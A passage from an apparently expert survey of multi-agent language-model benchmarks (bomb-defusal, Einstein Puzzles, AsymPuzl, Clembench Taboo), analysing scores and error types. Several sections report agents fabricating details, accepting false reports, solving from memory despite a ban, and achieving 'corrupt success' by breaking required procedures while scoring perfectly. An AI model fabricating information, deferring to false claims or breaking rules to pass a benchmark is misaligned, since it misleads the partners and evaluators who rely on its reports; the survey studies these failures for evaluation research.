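| Sonnet 4.6 | 62.9 | 51.6 | 77.9 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.4 | 59.4 | 74.0 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0 | 51.6 | 84.0 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 48.6 | 46.9 | 67.9 | 8.8 |
| InternVL 3.5 | 25.7 | 23.4 | 38.2 | 1.1 |
| Average | 49.7 | 46.6 | 68.4 | 7.3 |

Random guessing could score between 12.5% and 50% on the expert's questions, which had two to eight answer options. Parekh and colleagues give an exact chance level, 21.3%, only for questions about applying the rules. If the questions about impossible descriptions had a similar number of options, 49.7% is well above chance, but the models still missed about half of them.

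Parekh and colleagues don't give the number of options for the solver's questions, but 7.3% would beat random guessing only if a typical question had at least 14, which seems very unlikely. So the models were probably choosing a definite answer when the right choice was to say that there wasn't one, rather than guessing at random. Gemini did best, with 11 correct answers out of 91, and InternVL got one.

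A related test, in which the solver has to click on the right part of the bomb, includes an example of this ambiguity. The password module has five letters, each with its own "up" button, so an instruction to click the up button could mean any of the five. A careful solver would ask which letter the expert meant, because guessing will often change the wrong letter, and the expert won't know unless the solver reports it.

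These scores don't measure how often a model objects to a good description, so an expert that questioned everything would get full marks on the first two groups even though it would run out of time in the game.

### An expert that asks again

In one game transcript, InternVL was the solver and Sonnet the expert, and the bomb had a single password module. InternVL reported a display reading "RFBMNN" above a grid of colourful buttons lettered A to K, and a timer at 9:46. The time was wrong, because a bomb of this type starts with about three and a quarter minutes. The coloured letters were the location markers, which the solver was not supposed to mention.

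Sonnet found no module in the manual that matched the description, and said so. It asked whether the module had a small display, coloured buttons or wires, and gave no instructions. InternVL repeated its description with more detail but the same mistakes. Sonnet again replied that nothing matched, listed in plain words the kinds of module in its manual, and asked which came closest.

This is what the prompt asks of an expert, and it avoided a strike based on a false report. But Sonnet could have done better, because a display of letters strongly suggests the password module, which was on its own list. The colours seem to have misled it. Sonnet noticed that some of the information was bad, but the expert's manual is in black and white, so it had no way to tell that the colours were the mistake.

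### Reports that an expert accepts

In another game with the same two players, the expert caught some false reports and missed one. The module shows a word on a display above six buttons labeled with words. InternVL reported buttons labeled "WORDS" and "DUB". When Sonnet asked about the display, InternVL said it read "01823". InternVL also gave part of a serial number, "GS-548".

Sonnet rightly doubted both labels and the display, because the manual lists the words that can appear, and it asked the solver to look again. But it accepted the serial number, and noted in its reasoning that the last digit, 8, was even. InternVL had never turned the bomb to look at its sides, so it couldn't have seen a serial number. In this report's terms the number was fabricated, although InternVL gave it without being asked.

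The difference is that Sonnet could check the words against the manual but had no way to check the serial number. It had some reason for caution, since InternVL had called the number "partially visible", and the visible part might not include the last digit. The mistake did no harm because this module doesn't use the serial number, but on a bomb with wires, the last digit could determine which wire to cut.

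Parekh and colleagues found a more damaging case while building the benchmark. An early version of the software answered every action with "Final response processed." Solvers took this to mean that they had succeeded. After a wrong move that earned a strike, they often reported a green light, the sign of a solved module, and congratulated the expert. Both players then spent several turns praising each other while the timer ran down. The expert had little reason to object, because a solver should report a green light after a correct move, and only the solver could check the screen. Parekh and colleagues dropped that version of the software.

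A game between two copies of Qwen is a closer example of an expert accepting something implausible. The module was a keypad with four unusual symbols, which the solver has to press in the order given by one of six columns in the manual. The solver reported four Greek letters, each with three horizontal lines above it, though the lines did not exist. In its reasoning, the expert noted that no column matched. It then used the lines as a clue instead of questioning them, and told the solver to look in the manual for a column in which all four symbols had three lines above them.

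### Sending the solver to the manual

That instruction was also an unanswerable request, since the solver has no manual. The solver pointed this out and asked the expert to look instead. The expert reported that it had checked all six columns and found no match, but then asked the solver to compare its symbols with each column. The expert described a few of the symbols, so the solver could say whether it saw those, but it would again have needed the manual for the rest.

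GPT-5.2, playing the expert in a keypad game with Sonnet, made the same kind of request. When Sonnet described its four symbols, GPT-5.2 told it to compare them with the columns in the manual. Sonnet asked which column matched, and GPT-5.2 told it to find the column in the manual. Sonnet then noticed the problem, one exchange late, replied "I don't have the manual" and asked for the order in which to press the buttons.

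A correction doesn't always last. In another game between two copies of Qwen, the solver explained that it had no manual, but in its next message the expert told it to look at a list in the manual's second table. The expert also told it to press a button reading "THEY ARE", although the solver had already named all six buttons and that wasn't one of them. This was an error rather than a fabrication in the strict sense, because the expert had the manual and the list of buttons and could have worked out the right one.

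GPT-5.2, the expert, also asked Sonnet, the solver, for a screenshot, although the players can send only text. It had correctly noticed that Sonnet's description of some symbols was ambiguous, and asking for a better description would have been fine.

The way the expert receives its manual may encourage some of these requests. System prompts can't hold pictures, so the software puts the manual in the expert's first incoming message, which makes it appear to come from the solver. The expert might naturally assume that the solver still has it. Parekh and colleagues mention this odd delivery and explain it in the prompt. They write that experts treated the solver as unable to consult the manual in all their recorded games, but their own transcripts contradict this in at least three.

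Another possible cause is the instruction to give only "high-level instructions" and not to tell the solver how to act. "Find the matching column and press the symbols in order" is high-level, but useless to a solver who doesn't have the columns. Delivering the manual separately and rewording this instruction would show how much of the problem comes from the set-up. These transcripts are therefore weaker evidence of confusion about roles than they first appear.

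### Solving from memory

A solver can also break the rules without saying anything false, by defusing the bomb from memory. A large public web archive contained the official manual by May 2016, and all five models could give a plausible explanation of how to solve every type of module.

To test how well the models could defuse bombs from memory, Parekh and colleagues had each one play the single-module bombs without a manual or an expert. The table shows the percentage of bombs each model defused this way, next to its average as a solver with the five experts.

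| Solver | With an expert | Alone, without the manual |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 31.5 | 26.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.7 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.5 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 12.7 | 11.8 |
| InternVL 3.5 | 8.9 | 10.9 |
| Average | 20.9 | 16.9 |

All five models defused more of these bombs than random play, which defuses 2.7%, so they had some useful knowledge. On some modules, models did better without an expert than with one. GPT-5.2 defused all ten simple wire bombs from memory, but only 70% with an expert. On a harder wire module, Sonnet defused 70% from memory and 28% with an expert.

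This test shows that models can bypass their partner by using what they already know about the game, but not how often they do so in normal play. The test prompt told them to use that knowledge, whereas the normal prompt forbids it, and some solvers may obey. The score doesn't show which ones do. If GPT-5.2 ignored its expert and cut the right wire from memory, the program would record a success, even though the solver had taken over the expert's task.

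Transcripts give some direct evidence. In one keypad game, Sonnet was the solver and tried to work out why GPT-5.2's instructions differed from the rules Sonnet remembered. Using remembered rules breaks the ban on outside knowledge, but it could help a solver catch an expert's mistake. Without some knowledge of the manual, a solver can object only when an instruction doesn't fit what it sees.

In other games, a solver took over part of the expert's job without remembering the manual. Gemini decoded a word in Morse code by itself and then wrongly assumed it could look up the matching radio frequency in the manual. Sonnet, as the expert, found the right frequency. In a memory game, Qwen stopped following Sonnet's instructions and made up its own for the next step, while Sonnet waited despite having a chance to step in.

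Experts gain less from memory than solvers do. On the questions about applying the rules, the models averaged 58.2% with the manual and 22.0% without it, which is about the same as guessing. Only Gemini did clearly better than chance without the manual, at 36.5%. Parekh and colleagues suggest that seeing a module may help a solver remember what to do with it, while an expert has no picture to help it. The solver therefore has more reason to play alone, and it is also the player who can act without its partner.

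The best remedy is probably the one Parekh and colleagues propose, which is to randomise the solutions in future versions so that the manual on the internet no longer applies. A solver that relied on memory would then get strikes, and its rule-breaking would affect the score.

They also let each model play alone with the manual, so it had all the information. The average was 25.1%, compared with 20.9% for pairs, and they conclude that communication is itself a source of error. But the average for pairs includes many games with a weak expert. Two copies of the same model averaged 24.4%, almost the same as one copy playing alone. Qwen did much better alone and Gemini much worse. As in COMMA, splitting the information between two players doesn't seem to be the main reason for the low scores.

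### Deference or poor checking?

Parekh and colleagues leave open why experts let bad information pass. One possibility is sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with what its conversation partner seems to believe. Another is that the models are not good enough at comparing a description with the manual.

Several results suggest that the models were poor at checking. InternVL was the worst at spotting impossible descriptions and also by far the worst at reading the manual, scoring 29.3% against an average of 64.1%. An expert that can't read the manual can't tell when a description doesn't fit it. The questions also offered the objection as one of the answers, so a model could choose it without contradicting anyone in conversation. Checking is also harder for the expert, which has to rule out every case in a long manual, while a solver only has to see that one picture contains no black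 button. This could explain why Gemini caught 84% of the references to absent things as a solver but only 50% of the impossible descriptions as an expert. If it generally tended to agree with its partner, it would probably have done badly at both.

Some of the evidence for sycophancy also comes from Gemini, which read the manual better than Sonnet and GPT-5.2 but accepted more impossible descriptions than either. Reading skill therefore can't be the whole explanation, although the gap between Gemini and Sonnet is only nine questions out of 70. The keypad game between two copies of Qwen is stronger evidence. The expert noted in its reasoning that the description matched no column, but it still based its next instruction on the false report and didn't mention the mismatch until the solver had sent the question back.

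A habit of always giving a definite answer seems more likely than either explanation to account for the 7.3% on ambiguous questions. A solver that answers such a question isn't agreeing with a false claim, and it doesn't need to search a manual to see that there are five "up" buttons.

A fairly simple experiment could separate sycophancy from poor checking. Researchers could show an expert the same impossible description twice, once as a message from its partner and once as an unsigned note, and ask each time whether any bomb could look like that. If the expert caught the error only in the note, sycophancy would be the better explanation. If it missed the error both times, it probably can't do the check. On the present evidence, poor checking probably accounts for most of the errors in the multiple-choice tests. In the games, however, experts sometimes notice that something is wrong but ask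 the wrong question about it, which better checking alone wouldn't fix.

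## Sharing clues to place objects: the Einstein Puzzles experiments

The table-top game of Peng and colleagues is a version of the Einstein puzzle, a logic puzzle in which a list of clues leaves only one possible arrangement. Its two players have equal roles, and they are less sure of what the other has than players in the bomb games, who know roughly what their partner has.

Moves and messages follow a fixed format, so simple scripts can compare each one with the game's log and with the clues the player had. The error counts therefore don't depend on a model judge, unlike those for COMMA.

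### The table and the clues

The table has a bin at each corner, one in front of each player and a shared one in the middle. Each player can reach only the three bins on their own side and the shared bin. Each object starts in front of one of the players and belongs in a particular corner bin. If that bin is on the partner's side, the player has to leave the object in the shared bin for the partner.

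One clue gives the corner bin of a single object. Every other clue relates two objects, which belong either in the same bin or in different bins that share a row (the two bins on one player's side), share a column (two bins facing each other across the table) or are diagonal to each other. Peng and colleagues choose just enough clues to determine the whole arrangement and divide these clues between the players.

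On each turn, a player can move an object, share a clue, ask about an object or pass. Every turn counts as a step, and a pair fails if it hasn't finished after 30 steps. If a player tries to put an object in the wrong corner bin, the program blocks the move and the player loses the turn.

Players can ask about an object their partner has no clue about without breaking a rule, because the prompt only forbids asking for something they already know. But the fixed format has no message for "I don't know", so a partner without a clue can only do something else. The player who asked then has to guess whether the partner had nothing to share or ignored the request.

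### Combining two clues

In a small made-up game, player 1 sits at the bottom of the table with a ball in front of it. Player 2 sits at the top with a bear and a car. Player 1 knows that the bear belongs in the top-left bin, and that the bear and the car belong in the same row. Player 2 knows only that the car and the ball belong in the same column.

Player 1 can't place the ball yet, so it asks about the ball, and player 2 shares its clue. The car is in the bear's row but not in its bin, so it belongs at the top right. The ball is in the car's column, so it belongs at the bottom right, which player 1 can reach. The program refuses wrong placements, so when player 1 puts the ball there, player 2 learns that the ball belongs there. Player 2 can then work out that the car must go at the top right without hearing any of player 1's clues. A move can therefore convey information, just as a message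 can.

The general rule is easy to state in numbers. Write each corner bin as a pair $(r, c)$, where $r$ is 0 for the top row and 1 for the bottom, and $c$ is 0 for left and 1 for right. A clue about two objects gives the difference between their pairs: $(0,0)$ for the same bin, $(0,1)$ for the same row, $(1,0)$ for the same column and $(1,1)$ for a diagonal. Two clues with an object in common combine by addition, where $1 + 1 = 0$. The bear and the ball are therefore on a diagonal:

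$$(0,1) + (1,0) = (1,1).$$

Two row clues add up to $(0,0)$, which means the same bin. This is easy to get wrong. In one of their examples, Peng and colleagues conclude that A and C share a row because each shares a row with B. But by their definition of a row, A and C would have to be in the same bin.

The example also shows why the error counts depend on what a player knew at the time. If player 1 tries the bottom-left bin for the ball, that is an unlucky guess before it hears player 2's clue but a reasoning error afterwards, because its clues then allow only one bin. Trying to put the ball in the top-right bin is always an illegal move, because player 1 can't reach that bin.

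### Four sets of speaking rules

Peng and colleagues tested four versions of the game. In one, players may both share clues and ask for them. In another, they may share clues but not ask for them. In a third, they may ask for clues, but may share one only if their partner has asked about an object in it. In the last, they can't communicate.

GPT-4o played the version with both kinds of message. Peng and colleagues also trained three small open models, two Llama and one Qwen, on 1,000 solutions from a planning program, each with and without written reasoning before every action. Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) with written reasoning was the best of the small models at communicating. It completed 58.67% of 300 new games when it could both share and ask, 56.67% when it could share only on request, and 37.00% when it could share but not ask.

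Asking probably helps because a player can request the clue it needs, while a partner who volunteers clues has to guess which ones are useful. The rules can also prevent a player from sharing its clues. When Peng and colleagues paired a player that could only volunteer clues with one that could share them only when asked, the success rate was just 41%, even with a rule checker. The second player could never share its clues because the first couldn't ask for them.

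### Errors per step and errors per action

Peng and colleagues report most errors both as a percentage of all steps in the games and as a percentage of actions of the relevant kind, such as moves or requests. A single action can contain more than one error. The table covers Llama 3.1 with written reasoning, both kinds of message and no checker.

| Error | Share of all 6,704 steps | Share of relevant actions | Kind of error |
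|---|---|---|---|
| Takes an object from a bin where it isn't | 8.34% | 11.27% of moves | Impossible move |
| Takes an object from a bin out of reach | 1.43% | 1.94% of moves | Illegal move |
| Puts an object in a bin out of reach | 4.27% | 5.77% of moves | Illegal move |
| Shares a clue that either player has already shared | 14.04% | 59.86% of shares | Wasted turn |
| Asks about an object whose place it knows | 0.34% | 14.94% of requests | Rule violation |
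| Doesn't answer a request | 0.30% | 12.99% of requests | Depends on what it knew |
| Misapplies the clues it has | 28.22% | 38.15% of moves | Reasoning error |
| Guesses wrongly without enough clues | 8.64% | 11.64% of moves | Unlucky guess |

The two percentages differ most for requests. Pointless requests make up 0.34% of steps but about one in seven of all requests. The percentages imply that the models made only 154 requests, or about one every two games. Of these, 23 concerned an object the player already knew about and 20 went unanswered. With so few requests, the true rate of unanswered ones could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 19%.

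The training may explain part of this reluctance to ask. The planner's shortest solutions mostly involve sharing without being asked, so Peng and colleagues had to add slightly longer ones to include enough requests in the training data. But models without this training can also fail to ask. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, describe two copies of GPT-4o-mini working on an Einstein puzzle with six clues each. The copies took turns announcing clues, never asked each other for one, and got one of the 12 answers right. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* reports a related problem across 15 models. Groups of agents scored 30.1% when the facts were split between them, compared with 80.7% for one agent with all the facts, and the agents in groups often failed to consider what the others might know but hadn't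 mentioned.

The unanswered requests are hard to interpret. The label covers any failure to respond, with no condition that the partner had a clue to share. Some of the 20 may have been reasonable questions that the partner couldn't answer, and the format gave it no way to say so. The scripts have access to each player's clues, so they could separate these cases from requests that the partner ignored.

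Fabricated answers seem to be very rare here, since only about three replies to requests were wrong or irrelevant. However, no label covers cases where a player invents a clue and shares it without being asked.

Misapplied clues, the largest category, aren't rule violations, because the player is trying to do its own job and gets the logic wrong. The prompt explicitly forbids repeating a placement that the program has already refused, so repeats do break a rule, but the table doesn't count them separately. They could well be common, since Hernandez and Wilson (2026), in *PARLEY*, found that pairs of GPT-4o agents that failed other puzzles with split information often kept applying strategies that hadn't worked.

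### What the checker contributes

The full version of the rule checker tests the model's four proposed actions in three ways and picks the first action that passes. It checks whether the player can physically make the move, such as whether the bin is within reach. It compares messages with the conversation so far to catch repeated clues and pointless requests. It also combines the player's clues in every possible way, as in the example with the ball, and rejects placements that contradict the result.

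With this help, success rose from 58.67% to 89.33% for Llama 3.1 and from 51% to 80% for GPT-4o. Llama's misapplied clues fell from 28.22% of steps to 14.12%, and its repeated clues fell from 59.86% of shares to 39.44%. The remaining errors presumably come from turns when all four proposals were bad. This may happen fairly often, because Peng and colleagues used a setting that makes the four proposals similar.

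The checker does part of the reasoning, so the higher score doesn't show how well the model would play if the checker only stopped it from breaking rules. Peng and colleagues tested simpler checkers that help to answer that question. The table gives success rates for Llama 3.1 with written reasoning.

| Checker | Share and ask | Share only on request | Share only | No messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
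| None | 58.67% | 56.67% | 37.00% | 38.33% |
| Physical rules only | 65.67% | 62.33% | 38.67% | 42.67% |
| Messages only | 65.00% | 55.33% | 46.00% | – |
| Full, with combined clues | 89.33% | 82.67% | 65.33% | 54.33% |

When players could both share and ask, checking physical rules added 7.0 percentage points, checking messages added 6.3, and the full checker added 30.7. If the two smaller gains add up, they account for less than half of the improvement, and the checker's logic accounts for the other 17 points or so. Peng and colleagues didn't test the two simpler checkers together, so this split is only an estimate. Both smaller gains are also close to the margin of error.

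It makes sense that enforcing the physical rules helps so little, because an illegal move uses only one of the pair's 30 turns and the program would have blocked it anyway. A player that can't combine clues will keep wasting turns even if it only reaches for bins on its own side. So the 89.33% is better understood as the score of a model working with a logic program.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the checker would be difficult to move to another task, because someone would have to rewrite its logic. The simpler checks would transfer more easily. All three checks also rely on bad actions doing no lasting harm, which is true in Einstein Puzzles but not when defusing a bomb that allows three mistakes.

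### Winning without talking

When players could not send messages and there was no checker, Llama 3.1 without written reasoning completed 84.67% of games. This was far more than any pair that could talk, even though no player had enough clues to place every object.

The silent pairs succeeded by trial and error. The program rejects wrong placements and lets the player try again, so each rejection rules out a bin. Suppose a pair ignores its clues, and an object is equally likely to belong in any of the four corner bins. One player tries the two bins on its own side, then puts the object in the middle, and the partner tries the other two. Placing the object therefore takes one, two, four or five moves, with an average of three. Six objects would take about 18 moves, well below the limit of 30.

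The silent pairs played at about this pace. If every lost game ran to 30 steps, their published step count implies about 15.5 steps per won game. The games had five objects on average, which blind guessing would place in about 15 moves. The comparison is rough because it ignores turns on which a player has to pass, but it doesn't suggest that the clues helped much.

The error counts support this. Silent pairs misapplied their clues in 27.35% of steps, almost as often as the pairs that could talk (28.22%), and made wrong guesses in another 16.11%. Together, these errors come to nearly eight failed placements per game. Judging by success rates alone, the silent pairs would seem to have understood the puzzle much better.

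The models had also learned this trial and error from the planner's solutions for the silent version, which included games in which a player tried several bins in turn. Some models learned it less well than others. Qwen completed only 34.67% of the silent games, and Llama 3.1 fell to 38.33% when it wrote out its reasoning first. The Llama version that did learn the method could also use it in larger games. With seven or eight objects, it completed 72.5% of games in silence, while the talking version completed 31%.

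Peng and colleagues see a safety risk in agents that succeed without learning the rules. The concern is reasonable, but the silent pairs' high score mostly hides bad reasoning rather than rule-breaking in the narrow sense. They almost never reached for a bin on the partner's side, whereas talking pairs did so in up to 5.7% of steps. The prompt also allowed the silent pairs to guess when they had no clue to go on.

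More recent experiments show that success can also hide rule-breaking. *Sanzaru* (Li, An and Du, 2026) divides a bomb puzzle among three agents, one that can't hear, one that can't speak and one that can't see. The prompts explain these limits, and the program records every message to a teammate that can't receive it, such as speech to the agent that can't hear. Teams sent such messages in 19% of the games they lost and 11% of the games they won. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the seven models, did so in 12 of its 186 wins and in none of its losses.

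The same thing happens outside games. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examines 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score on a benchmark that checks only the final state of a database and the agent's final message. In 48 of them, the agent broke at least one required procedure. Some violations were fairly minor, such as writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) introduces the term "corrupt success" for tasks an agent completes by breaking rules that a real system would have to enforce.

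### Playing with people

Peng and colleagues also had people play with the models. In an early study, 12 college students finished every game, whichever version of the model they played with, so the success rate couldn't distinguish the versions. Games with silent agents took longer, however. Students often felt that the silent agents had told them something useful, because they interpreted the agents' moves as messages.

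For a larger study, Peng and colleagues recruited 32 people online and excluded two who performed poorly. The other 30 each played 12 games, three with each version of the model, and some games had as many as eight objects. Nobody told them that the versions differed. Participants could share and ask for information freely, and every version of the model used the full checker.

People succeeded in 91.1% of games with silent agents and 92.2% with agents that could talk. But the silent agents made 3.64 rejected placements per game, compared with 1.92 for the talking agents, and people found them more confusing. People could tell that something was odd even when they succeeded, but the questionnaire asked only whether the agent's behavior was confusing, so it doesn't show whether they knew what the agent had done wrong.

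A person can also make up for a weak partner, which may be why the success rates were so similar. The person has half of the clues and can combine them properly. When the program rejects one of the agent's placements, the person sees this too and can rule out a bin.

### A similar puzzle that newer models solve

*AsymPuzl*, a paper by Cadet, Koh and Chin from the ESANN conference in April 2026, reports much better results on another puzzle with split information. One agent, Alice, knows only the order of a row of shapes, and the other, Bob, knows only the color of each shape. They exchange messages and fill in their own copies of the puzzle until both copies are correct.

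GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 solved all 30 five-piece puzzles under each of six feedback conditions, including one with no feedback. They also solved all 30 puzzles with 20 pieces, and GPT-5 took at most two turns on 29 of them. It did this by sending everything it knew in one message. Among the weaker models, GPT-4o solved 40% of the five-piece puzzles without feedback, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama model solved none.

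These results show that models can cooperate reliably when information is split. But the task is easier than the Einstein puzzle in several ways.

| | Einstein Puzzles | AsymPuzl |
|---|---|---|
| Does a player know what kind of information the partner has? | No | Yes, from the prompt |
| How much can one message contain? | One clue | Everything the player knows |
| What does a message cost? | A turn | Nothing extra |
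| What does the player do with the answer? | Combine it with other clues | Match shapes to colors |
| Does a player ever need the partner to move something? | Yes | No |

A player in AsymPuzl can send its whole view at once, so it hardly has to decide what to share or ask. Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.3 70B usually did this when there were only a few pieces. With more pieces, they began to ask for a few colors at a time, mixed wrong information into their questions and ignored some of each other's requests. Llama 3.3 solved none of the puzzles with 20 pieces.

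Trial and error could also work in AsymPuzl when the program shows a player which of its positions are wrong. With five pieces, a player could try each of the five possibilities in every position and finish within five of the 15 allowed turns, without reading any messages. The scores without feedback are therefore better evidence of cooperation, and GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 were perfect there too.

The puzzle doesn't prevent unanswerable requests either. A longer preprint by Cadet, Koh and Chin (2025), also titled *AsymPuzl*, includes a conversation between two copies of GPT-4o. Alice assumed that Bob could see its copy of the puzzle, and asked Bob to confirm that it matched. According to Bob's prompt, only Alice knew the order, but Bob replied with a made-up order that contradicted the one Alice had given earlier. Alice's request is harder to excuse than a futile question in the Einstein game,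 because players in AsymPuzl know what kind of information their partner has.

GPT-5 handled uncertainty better. In some games, Cadet and colleagues added shapes to Alice's list that weren't part of the puzzle. GPT-5, playing Alice, listed the shapes and asked Bob for the color of each, or the word "invalid" if a shape didn't belong. Bob could then report that it had no match, which players can't do with the fixed messages of the Einstein game. GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 still solved every puzzle, but with ten extra shapes Claude 3.5 solved only 3.3%.

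The difference between the models probably matters as much as the difference between the tasks. GPT-4o did poorly in both games, with 51% in the Einstein game and between 27% and 63% on five-piece AsymPuzl, depending on the feedback. Peng and colleagues didn't test any model as strong as GPT-5, but Sun and colleagues tested models that strong on 32 tasks that a single model could usually solve. Stronger models' performance dropped less when the information was split between two copies, and all 11 models' performance dropped least on logic puzzles with constraints. On those puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did better in pairs than alone. A current model would therefore probably do much better at the Einstein game than Llama 3.1 did.

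However, stronger models don't always share what they know. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told agents to maximise the group's revenue in a setting where senders lost nothing by sharing information. Several widely used models understood the task but still withheld information. A small bonus for sharing helped.

Newer models still lose track of what their partners can do when communication is more difficult. In the three-agent bomb game of Li and colleagues, the seven models won between 20% and 86% of their games. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 90% of the puzzles alone, but three copies of it working as a team solved only 41%. In 67% of the lost games across all models, an agent assumed a teammate could see or do something it couldn't, for example by naming a wire's color to the agent that can't see. Language models labeled these errors, so the exact figure is uncertain.

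## Forbidden words and one-word clues: Taboo and Codenames

In Taboo and Codenames, players can say too much as well as too little, which was a frequent problem in the Einstein game. One player knows the answer and has to lead a partner to it without using the most obvious words. A program can detect forbidden words by comparing strings, so these games don't need a model judge. But such checks also make mistakes, and how much researchers can learn from a violation depends on how the program responds to it.

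### Taboo with a program as referee

In *Clembench*'s version of Taboo, the clue-giver may not use the target word, the three related words, or any part or variant of them. The guesser has three tries. The program checks each clue before the guesser sees it and ends the game if the clue breaks a rule.

The guesser's prompt explains the format and the number of tries but doesn't mention forbidden words, so the guesser would have no reason to object if an illegal clue got through.

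Schlangen and colleagues give an example game where the target is "winter" and the forbidden related words are "cold", "snow" and "season". Llama 3.3 70B described a "time of year with shortest days and lowest temperatures", and another copy of the model guessed "winter" at once. The clue is legal because it conveys the cold without using the word. "The cold season after autumn" would have been illegal because it contains both "cold" and "season".

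"A wintry time of year" is harder for a program to judge. The rule forbids "wintry" because it is a form of "winter", but a program that searches for the string "winter" would miss it. The same kind of search would reject a harmless clue about parents who scold their children for going out without a coat, because "scold" contains "cold".

| Word in the clue | Do the rules allow it? | Program that compares whole words | Program that searches for the letters |
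|---|---|---|---|
| cold | No | Rejects it | Rejects it |
| colder | No | Misses it | Rejects it |
| wintry | No | Misses it | Misses it |
| scold | Yes | Accepts it | Wrongly rejects it |
| chilly | Yes | Accepts it | Accepts it |

The ban on parts of words is even harder to automate. It presumably means parts with a meaning of their own, such as "sun" in "sunflower". A program that applied the ban literally would reject any clue for "winter" that contained the word "in". A dictionary of related word forms would catch "wintry" and "colder" without rejecting "scold". The published description of the game doesn't cover how the program recognises variants, so it's hard to tell which of these mistakes the program makes.

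### Following the rules and playing well

*Clembench* measures rule-following by the share played, the percentage of games that reach a win or a loss without the program aborting them. The quality score covers only those games. In Taboo, a correct answer on guess $n$ scores $100/n$, and three wrong guesses score 0. The "winter" game scores 100, and a correct second guess would have scored 50.

An aborted game has no quality score. According to the prompt, a describer who uses a forbidden word loses the game, but in the statistics such a game counts as aborted, not lost. Games with formatting errors also count as aborted. In one published example, where the target was "israel", the program aborted the game because the clue didn't begin with the required "CLUE:". A low share of games played may therefore mean that a model often uses forbidden words, or only that it adds a polite sentence before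 its clue.

The overall result, called the clemscore, multiplies the average quality by the average share played. If $\bar{q}$ is the average quality across all the games and $\bar{p}$ is the average share played (in per cent), then

$$\text{clemscore} = \bar{q} \times \frac{\bar{p}}{100}.$$

GPT-4's 2023 results show how this works. The other games include a task in which one player tells the other how to copy a simple drawing, and versions of the word puzzle Wordle.

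| Game | Share played (%) | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 94.92 | 76.19 |
| Wordle | 100 | 3.67 |
| Wordle with a clue | 100 | 49.67 |
| Wordle with a clue and a critic | 100 | 49.11 |
| Drawing | 77.50 | 89.06 |
| Identifying a picture | 100 | 75.00 |
| Tracking what the partner knows | 100 | 90.79 |
| Average | 96.06 | 61.93 |

The clemscore is $61.93 \times 0.9606$, or about 59.5, which matches the published 59.48 apart from rounding.

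The formula averages across games before it multiplies, so it doesn't connect violations to the game in which they happened. Suppose a model finishes half its Taboo games with perfect quality and all its Wordle games with a quality of 0. Its average completion rate is 75% and its average quality is 50, so its clemscore is 37.5. Multiplying within each game first would give 50 for Taboo and 0 for Wordle, an average of 25.

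### Taboo in 2023

This table gives the Taboo results for several pairs from 2023. Claude 1.3 played 52 games and the other pairs 59. The last column counts each aborted game as zero, unlike the published quality scores.

| Describer | Guesser | Aborted | Lost | Won | Quality of finished games | Quality with aborted games as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 3 | 8 | 48 | 76.19 | 72.3 |
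| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 20 | 2 | 37 | 93.59 | 61.9 |
| Claude 1.3 | Claude 1.3 | 12 | 7 | 33 | 68.75 | 52.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 18 | 11 | 30 | 71.95 | 50.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 18 | 12 | 29 | 62.60 | 43.5 |
| Vicuna | Vicuna | 56 | 0 | 3 | 100 | 5.1 |

Vicuna, a small open model, has the best quality score because it finished only three games and won each on the first guess. Leaving out unfinished games also raises one of GPT-4's scores, though less obviously. As describer, GPT-4 scored 93.59 with GPT-3.5 as its guesser and only 76.19 with a copy of itself, although it won 11 fewer games with GPT-3.5. Of the 37 wins with GPT-3.5, 36 came on the first guess. The program aborted 20 of the other 23 games, so the average excludes most of the difficult ones.

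GPT-4 probably describes words better than GPT-3.5, since it won 37 games to GPT-3.5's 29 when each described for the other. *Clembench* interprets the difference between their quality scores, 62.60 and 93.59, as evidence of this, but much of that difference comes from missing games.

The table also doesn't show for certain which player broke the rules. When GPT-3.5 was the describer, the program aborted 18 games whichever model was guessing, which suggests that GPT-3.5's clues caused the aborts. When GPT-4 was the describer, the program aborted 3 games with GPT-4 guessing and 20 with GPT-3.5 guessing. *Clembench* attributes these games to GPT-3.5 as well. A guesser has no forbidden words, so GPT-3.5 could only have broken the format, yet it added no aborted games when it guessed for its own copy. GPT-4 may instead have broken a rule more often in its second clue, after an unexpected guess.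 The program must identify whose message it rejects, but the published totals don't separate the two players, or forbidden words from formatting errors.

Taboo was one of only two games in which GPT-4 didn't finish every round. *Clembench* suggests that a rule about what not to say may be harder for models to follow. That is plausible, but three aborted rounds are not much evidence, especially if formatting errors caused some of them.

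### Later scores and training on games

Schlangen and colleagues compare models with people who played 10 to 15 rounds of each game. The people followed the format in every round and scored 80.5 for quality in Taboo, not far above GPT-4's 76.19 in 2023. Across four games, the people averaged 86.93, while OpenAI's o3-mini, then the best model on the public leaderboard, averaged 82.23. That model dates from January 2025, so the gap may well have closed since.

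*Playpen* (Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues, 2025) reports that o3-mini also had the leaderboard's top clemscore in May 2025, at 70. That score isn't directly comparable with GPT-4's 59.48, because the benchmark had more games by then.

Horst and colleagues also tested whether practice improves rule-following. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on seven games, including Taboo, and tested it on new rounds of those games and on other games, including Codenames. In imitation training, the model learned from transcripts of other models' successful games. In preference training, it learned from pairs of better and worse moves. In reinforcement learning, it played each round eight times with itself and learned from the scores.

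| Training | Trained games: played (%) | Trained games: quality | New games: played (%) | New games: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.50 | 33.15 | 54.53 | 45.08 |
| Imitation | 70.48 | 56.91 | 50.55 | 44.58 |
| Imitation, then preference | 71.90 | 46.29 | 48.26 | 43.43 |
| Reinforcement learning | 57.55 | 43.25 | 67.38 | 50.34 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 63.22 | 38.44 | 67.26 | 47.29 |

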